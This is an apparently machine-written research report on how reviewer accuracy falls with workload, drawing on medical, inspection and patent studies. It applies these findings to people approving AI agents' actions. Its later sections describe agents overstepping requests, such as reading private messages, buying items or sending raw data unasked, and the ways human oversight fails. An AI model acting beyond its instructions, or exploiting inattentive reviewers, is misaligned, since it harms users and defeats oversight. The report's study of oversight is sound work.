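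Predictable review can distort an agent's behaviour. If the company retrains an agent on reviewers' verdicts, the corrections will cover only the kinds of action that people review, and mistakes in other kinds will persist. An agent that can tell which actions people will check could also learn to be careful only with those. The company can reduce both risks by drawing the audit sample from all kinds of action, and only after the agents have acted.

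## How review quality changes with volume in medicine and inspection

The example company's plan assumes that reviewers catch 70% of wrong refunds, whether they are checking their first refund of the day or their hundredth. Its audits depend on a similar assumption, because auditors who overlook errors make the agents look safer than they are. Radiologists, airport screeners, food inspectors and patent examiners have done comparable work for decades, and researchers have measured how their judgments change with the number of cases, the time per case and the hours already worked.

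### Four ways volume can lower quality

A *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a prompt that recurs without consequence. Reviewers may also have too little time for each case. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of misses and calls for a different remedy.

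| Explanation | When reviewers miss more | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Late in a session, with some recovery after a break | Breaks, shorter sessions, a change of task |
| Prevalence effect | Whenever errors are rare, even early in a session | A filter that raises the share of wrong cases, or practice on known errors with feedback |
| Too little time | Whenever minutes per case fall, at any hour | Fewer cases per reviewer |
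| Habituation | When the same prompt keeps coming back | Fewer repeated and uninformative prompts |

People often confuse these effects because a rise in volume can cause several at once. Suppose the company lowers its escalation threshold, so reviewers get 400 refunds a day instead of 200 but still have only 600 minutes for them. Each refund now gets a minute and a half instead of three. The added refunds are less risky, so a smaller share of all the refunds reviewed are wrong, and more of the prompts are false alarms. If reviewers then miss more errors, extra breaks are unlikely to help much, because their sessions are no longer than before.

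### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion

When the detection rate falls, reviewers may have become worse at telling wrong actions from right ones, or they may want stronger evidence before they flag anything. *Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities. It assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then:

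*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false rejection rate))

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

In this invented example, a rested reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds but only 68% two hours later. To explain the drop, we need the false rejection rate as well as the detection rate. The last column assumes, as before, that 3% of refunds are wrong, a missed error costs $200, and stopping a correct refund costs $10.

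| | Detection rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | Criterion | Loss per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | $2,200 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 68% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | $2,400 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 68% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.2 | $3,650 |

Lower sensitivity raises the loss by about two thirds. The stricter criterion raises it by only about a tenth, because the reviewer also stops fewer good refunds, and it would save money if stopping a good refund cost $20 instead of $10. Feedback or clearer instructions about what to flag can shift the criterion, but restoring sensitivity is more likely to require rest, more time or better information.

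### Vigilance in the laboratory

Research on vigilance began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They also performed worse after about half an hour.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) cite a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues for the claim that the decline in vigilance is worst when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. According to the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, sensitivity falls only when both conditions are present, and in other tasks the decline comes from a changing criterion.

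Some apparent losses of sensitivity may also be changes in criterion. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites work from 2016 showing that a change in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) studied a task that demands continuous attention and concluded that the vigilance decrement was characterized by shifts in criterion rather than declines in sensitivity (*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*).

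Experiments with medical images are closer to reviewing. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments in which 8 to 22 people each read 27 to 100 images. The 2024 paper cites this re-analysis as evidence of a vigilance decrement, but warns that people in experiments know no patient will suffer if they miss something. The six experiments also used a much higher proportion of images with disease than a clinic would see.

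### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used simulated airport baggage screening to test how the rarity of targets affects search. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and, in a follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, in US airport screeners.

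People also tend to miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see wrong refund amounts every day might likewise overlook a forged invoice that turns up once a year.

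*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains what changes when targets become rare. People look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, find fewer targets, and raise fewer false alarms. This is mostly because they require more evidence before reporting a target and search for less time. Being somewhat stricter about what to report is sensible when errors are rare, but it becomes harmful when the rare error is very expensive, as with a payment to a new payee.

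The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection of rare targets inserted short bursts of cases with frequent targets and told people whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, which are planted cases, gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen every case. It also notes that some misses are slips of the hand by people used to answering "nothing here". A button for reopening the last case might let people correct some of these.

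The rarity of errors gives the example company another reason to screen refunds with a classifier before people review them. Reviewers should find errors more easily in a queue where 23% of refunds are wrong than in one where 3% are, which may offset the greater difficulty of the cases the classifier leaves for them.

Random audits have the opposite problem because only about 1% of routine edits are wrong. In the laboratory, misses quadrupled when targets were that rare. If auditors caught 40% of wrong edits instead of 80%, the clean audit of 300 edits described earlier would put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.5% rather than 1.25%.

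### Food inspectors over the day

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, compared American food-safety inspections by the same inspector at the same establishment at different points in the inspector's working day. Their main estimates, given in the online supplement, are based on 12,017 inspections. Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the number of violations cited by 3.73%, which amounts to 14% fewer after four hours. Inspectors also cited 5.0% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past the usual end of their shift.

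Part of the reason is that inspections became 3.1% shorter with each hour. Inspectors may also have cut back mainly on less serious violations. Citations for critical violations, which contribute most directly to illness, fell by 2.86% an hour, compared with 4.30% for other violations. The risk of finishing late had no clear effect on citations for critical violations.

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, a 2017 working paper by Ibanez and Toffel, found a tiny tendency for inspectors to visit dirtier kitchens later, so the order of visits is unlikely to explain the fall in citations. Restaurants visited later might have tidied up after hearing from a neighbour that an inspector was nearby. Nobody knows the true number of violations in each kitchen. Ibanez and Toffel assume that every fall in citations means missed violations, but a tired inspector might also make fewer mistaken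 or trivial citations.

Inspectors also cited about 8% more violations at an establishment if the one they had visited just before had a clearly worsened record. This resembles the prevalence effect, in that recently finding problems seems to make people look harder or flag more readily.

If reviewers' performance at the example company declined at the same hourly rate, their detection rate for refunds would fall from 70% at the start of the day to about 58% after five hours. Across refunds and payments, the company would prevent about 9% less loss than it expects, a difference of roughly $610 a day.

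### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence about time per case comes from the US Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), studied more than a million applications that the office settled between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, and the office allows them 10–15% less time after each promotion to a higher pay grade.

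Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions. Some promotions and pay rises left the time allowance unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of seniority. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners did not simply receive better inventions.

When a patent examiner's review time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to combine evidence from several sources.

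Rushed examiners could grant more patents because they make fewer unjustified rejections, so more grants alone do not prove more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventors also obtained patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. The inventors succeeded there less often when the American examiner had had less time, which suggests that many of the extra patents were weak.

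Time pressure leads to more approvals because the law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state grounds for rejection. An approval gate can have the same effect if reviewers must give reasons for stopping an agent but can let it proceed with one click.

### Repeated alerts

Medical software interrupts doctors with so many warnings that they override between 49% and 96% of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the 112 primary-care clinicians they studied in and around New York received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine.

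Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference.

These effects are large enough that adding reminders could reduce the amount of preventive care delivered. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or six reminders over ten visits. If the relationship is causal, a fourth reminder per visit would lower acceptance to 14%, and a fifth to about 10%. The number accepted over ten visits would then fall to 5.6 with four reminders per visit and 4.9 with five.

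The study gives less support to simple habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it many times. Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in response. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. General overload doesn't fit all the results either, because clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders.

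The study compared different clinicians, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, and Ancker and colleagues did not judge which overrides were mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a company should first remove approval requests that repeat a question the reviewer has already answered, such as whether an agent may reorder the same item from the same supplier.

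### Breast screening over a session

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from breast screening in England, where two specialists read every woman's mammograms. The CO-OPS trial tested an inexpensive remedy for tiredness. According to its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, software randomly assigned each batch to be read by the two specialists in either the same order or opposite orders. If readers tire as they go, opposite orders should help, because the cases one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first.

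The trial, published in 2016, covered more than a million women at 46 screening centres. Reversing the order had no effect on cancer detection. But the batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so this result alone can't rule out a decline over longer sessions.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then used the trial's records to study longer sessions. Their 2024 analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. They counted how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since the last break of at least 20 minutes, up to 200, or about two hours of work for a typical reader. They also used cancer registrations from the following three years to find cancers that screening had missed. This is rare in studies of inspection, where researchers usually see only the errors that inspectors report.

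Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers detected over a session. The recall rate, which is the share of women whom the reader wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. Their *d′* stayed about the same while their criterion became stricter. In this setting the stricter criterion was an improvement, because it spared healthy women unnecessary tests without measurably reducing the number of cancers detected.

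The order of the cases does not explain the pattern. In the half of the trial where the two specialists read the cases in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went on, even though one reader's late cases were the other's early ones. The recall rate rose again after a break, and rose more after a longer one. Breaks therefore brought back some of the false alarms without clearly improving detection.

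"No significant change" is still compatible with a modest decline. For every five additional cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, did find a small loss in detection. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the number of cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19%. The study did not count missed cancers, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later. But both countries' results could also be correct. Norwegian readers spent less time on each case, so speeding up may have reduced their detection more, and a similar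 shift in the criterion for recall misses more cancers if readers are already reluctant to recall women.

### Nurses on the telephone

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested it in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, using data from a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The full data set covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. A journal accepted the study's hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to these data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

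Their main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue in essentially random order. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often fall back on their usual rating for that type of complaint.

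Neither happened to any meaningful extent. Across 9,648 calls, the average urgency rating differed by 0.05 standard deviations between the shifts, and the odds of choosing the usual rating were only 7% higher for the tired nurses, a difference well within the margin of error. Comparing calls just before and just after a break also showed no sign of fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the hypothesized effect.

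Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at eight in the morning and 19.3% at six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think this is because the callers changed, since people with different problems ring at different times and ordinary clinics close in the evening. A cruder analysis would have mistaken the rise for growing caution among the nurses. The same objection applies to many of the studies that use time of day as a measure of tiredness, and would apply to a company that noticed its reviewers rejecting fewer refunds in the afternoon without checking whether the refund requests were the same.

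The best-known study of decision fatigue looked at eight judges, who seemed much more likely to grant parole early in the day or after a meal. Its critics have mainly argued that the effect was overestimated. Andersson and colleagues add that an unpublished replication found a weaker effect and that later studies of judges have had mixed results. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 studies, most of which concern health care or finance. One found that, across 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. But analysts may issue many forecasts on days with a lot of unexpected news, when forecasting is harder anyway.

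The Swedish study did not measure whether the nurses' ratings were correct. A tired nurse who rated some callers too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged. The pace was moderate, at about 21 calls in a typical shift, and software guided the nurses' questions.

### Why the results differ

The food-inspection and breast-screening results are compatible, although they appear to conflict. If detection fell by 3.73% an hour, as it did for the food inspectors, two hours of work would reduce it by about 7%. The breast-screening data suggest a fall of about 8% over a similar period, but are also consistent with no fall. Both studies are evidence against a sharp drop within half an hour like the one in Mackworth's clock experiment.

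The type of task explains much of that difference. A radar signal disappears if the operator looks away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Control over the pace also seems to matter. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection declined mainly when bags came quickly.

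Most reviews of agent actions are more like reading mammograms than watching radar, because the reviewer can look at a refund record, for example, for as long as they need to decide. Watching an agent's steps scroll past live is closer to watching radar, so a company that needs live monitoring should expect reviewers' attention to fade much sooner. It could avoid this by having the software pause the agent at risky steps.

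Radiologists performed steadily over two hours of breast screening, but reviewers at the example company may not. Mammogram readers in England examine images from at least 5,000 women a year and know that a missed cancer may kill someone. A reviewer of $60 refunds may have less training and less reason to stay alert.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Mammogram readers recalled 30% fewer women by the end of a long session, which could easily have been mistaken for a serious lapse without the registry data. A company that tracks only how many actions its reviewers stop could make the same mistake. It should compare detection and false rejection rates on similar cases early and late in the day. Small changes are hard to detect this way. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 60% takes about 350 known errors in each half of the day, so most companies will have to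 rely partly on evidence from other fields.

Where judgments did change, they usually moved towards the answer that required the least work. Food inspectors wrote fewer citations, patent examiners granted more applications, clinicians dismissed more reminders and radiologists recalled fewer women. For agent actions, that answer is usually approval, so reviewers under pressure will probably let more wrong actions through rather than stop more right ones. This will harm the company mainly where missed errors are expensive.

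This matters when the company decides where to save time. If reviewers have to hurry, they should do so on refunds rather than payments. If the company halved the time for each refund and checked 400 at random instead of 200, it would come out ahead as long as the detection rate stayed above 35%, half its present level. Halving the time for each of the 50 payments would free 300 minutes for refund reviews, worth $420 a day. But every percentage point of detection on payments is worth $100 a day, so the change would lose money if the detection rate fell more than 4.2 points from 60%. Examining a patent takes much longer than checking a payment, but a rise of 10 to 19 points in the grant rate suggests that halving the time can easily do more damage than a 4.2-point drop in detection.

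## How well people review AI agents

Most people who review AI agents are users waiting for the agent to finish a task, not professional reviewers like radiologists or patent examiners. Each approval prompt interrupts them. Many of these users are programmers, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled. The evidence on how well they review comes from experiments, usage records and surveys, which measure different things.

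### One dangerous command among routine ones

In the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the dangerous command did not run it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's classifier, blocked 937 of them.

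The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. It also blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Having both check every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that volume harms the review of agents, but it is not proof, because Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the prompt appeared after a set time, testers who approved everything without reading would have got through more prompts by then, so they would make up more of the late group and lower its block rate.

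The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect. Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so the study cannot show whether they failed to recognise dangerous commands or were reluctant to refuse any command. The company also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default.

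If the example company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, its best plan would avoid about $1,520 of loss a day instead of $6,840. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the company's reviewers have no other task and spend 12 minutes on each payment, whereas the testers were trying to get coding done.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Careful and careless users can both have a rate this high, because most of the actions are fine. Suppose users should refuse 1% of prompts. One user reads every prompt, stops 70% of the bad actions and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. Another refuses 3% of prompts at random. Both approve about 97% of prompts, but the second stops only 3% of the bad actions. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise mean that users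 became less careful or that Claude asked for fewer unreasonable things.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Users do push back on some requests, then. But they may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, so the gap does not measure how many dangerous actions they miss.

As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users now oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

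That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting concern danger. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they would stop a harmful command that takes a second to run.

### Reviewing the same agents for months

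Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

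| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

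Reviewers became more lenient towards agents but not towards human programmers. In January 2025, people who reviewed code from both in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human programmers'. By June, the rate for human programmers had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did.

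Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also reduced their comments the most. This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, whether the change is good or they have stopped checking.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and developers did update these agents during 2025. If reviewers always approve 60% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones, a fall in the share of faulty changes from 64% to 35% would raise the approval rate from 28% to 42% without any loss of care. The approval rate would rise just as much if the code stayed the same and reviewers began to approve about a third of the faulty changes instead of a tenth. A company would want to review less in the first case and intervene urgently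 in the second, but it could not tell which case it was in from its approval records alone.

### Errors that look like finished work

An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

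Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in only 40 did they test a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

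*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found the same weakness in ordinary work, where some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have been enough on the other tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

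A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

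Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their second-round checks addressed the actual requirements, although they did not check more often. Practice could also explain the improvement.

Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect, but only 3% of refunds in the example company are wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

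*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence. It reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. One participant who was ordering food believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items, although only two were in the basket.

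The researchers then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (Hedges' *g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). The study was small, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that reviewers' speed and their feelings about a review tool can be misleading measures of how well it works.

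### What the prompt tells the reviewer

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

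*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of approval prompt, and many of its cases were of this kind. Each of the 80 volunteers used one type of prompt to make 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe actions. The last column gives *d′*, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, calculated from the study's approval rates.

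| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median time | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

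People refused more safe actions as the prompts became more detailed, but *d′* rose too, so the extra information also helped them tell safe actions from unsafe ones. It is uncertain whether the last step, stating the consequence, helped. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

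Reviewers took twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest. Judging by the median times, a reviewer with an endless queue of equally risky actions would stop about a fifth more unsafe ones per hour with the shortest prompt, because they would review twice as many actions. This is another reason for the example company to save time on refunds, most of which go unreviewed, rather than on payments.

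### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven wrong ones. In a second group, a model decided on eight harmless actions and asked people about the other ten. This group approved 46% of the seven, so people were no more discerning when they received fewer prompts and a larger share of them were wrong. But 18 prompts is already a light load. The first group spent an average of only 142 seconds on all of them, or about eight seconds each.

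Some approvals may reflect disagreement about what counts as overreach. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. The group approved 32% of the other actions.

A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 67% of the overreach they saw. Overall, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action, yet the three groups felt similarly in control. It is unclear from the experiment why the third group approved so much. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

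### What developers report about their own habits

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

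About 77% of them also said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. If they do this in practice, they are more careful with dangerous prompts than their average across all prompts suggests. But the tester study, where the dangerous command came up during routine work, suggests that people often fail to notice which prompts need extra care.

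Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can expose a password while writing code that looks fine.

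Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless developers may encounter more incidents, so the gap does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it suggests that a company should not expect a warning email to make developers review much more carefully.

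Developers who inspected the line-by-line differences between old and new code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

### Whether volume is the cause, and whether anyone measured harm

No study here randomly assigned people different numbers of reviews while keeping everything else the same. The table shows how each study handled review volume, whether its researchers knew which actions were wrong, and whether they measured actual harm.

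| Evidence | How the number of reviews varied | Errors known | Actual harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | Within a session, perhaps not at random | Yes | No |
| Yu and colleagues | With each reviewer's experience | No | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Six tasks for everyone | Yes | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Twelve decisions for everyone | Yes | No |
| Yan | 18 or about 10 prompts, depending on the design | Yes | No |
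| Wu and colleagues, Salerno and colleagues | Not measured | No | No |
| Anthropic, real sessions | Users chose manual approval or auto mode | Judged by a model | Yes |

Yan's experiment comes closest to a causal test because its first two groups were randomly assigned. But those groups also differed in which actions a model handled for them, and neither faced close to 50 prompts. The tester study and the pull-request study cover heavier loads and show the expected decline, but both have other possible explanations. A proper test would plant known errors at random points in sessions of different lengths. To detect a fall from 17% to 5%, it would need roughly 105 planted errors early and 105 late.

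Evidence about harm is even more limited. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

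*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, people approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear, such as a request to run a script whose contents they could not see. In 80 cases, including some of those 31, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often either kind of approval leads to damage.

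In those 80 cases nobody was reviewing, so a study of how well people answer prompts would not have counted them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the habit of switching prompts off to their volume, which can reach hundreds in a session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Much of the harm from too many prompts may therefore come from people no longer reviewing at all. A company can prevent this among its own staff by not letting them switch the prompts off, but only if it also keeps the number of prompts bearable.

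## Setting how much each reviewer is given

In the example company's plan, reviewing an average refund is worth $4.20 no matter how many other actions the reviewer checks that day. But if a heavier load makes reviewers miss more, each extra review lowers the value of all the others. The company should then add a review only if that review is expected to prevent more loss than it causes by making the reviewer less attentive to the rest.

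### The cost of one more review

Let *V* be the total expected harm of the actions a reviewer already has, *v* the expected harm of one more action, and *d*(*n*) the detection rate of someone who reviews *n* actions. Adding the action pays if:

*v* × *d*(*n* + 1) > *V* × (*d*(*n*) − *d*(*n* + 1))

The left side is the harm the new review should catch, and the right side is the harm the reviewer will now miss among the other actions.

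Suppose a reviewer has ten important actions with an expected harm of $100 each, and the company could add routine ones with an expected harm of $1 each. The detection rate is 0.8 minus 0.002 for every action reviewed. (These figures are invented.)

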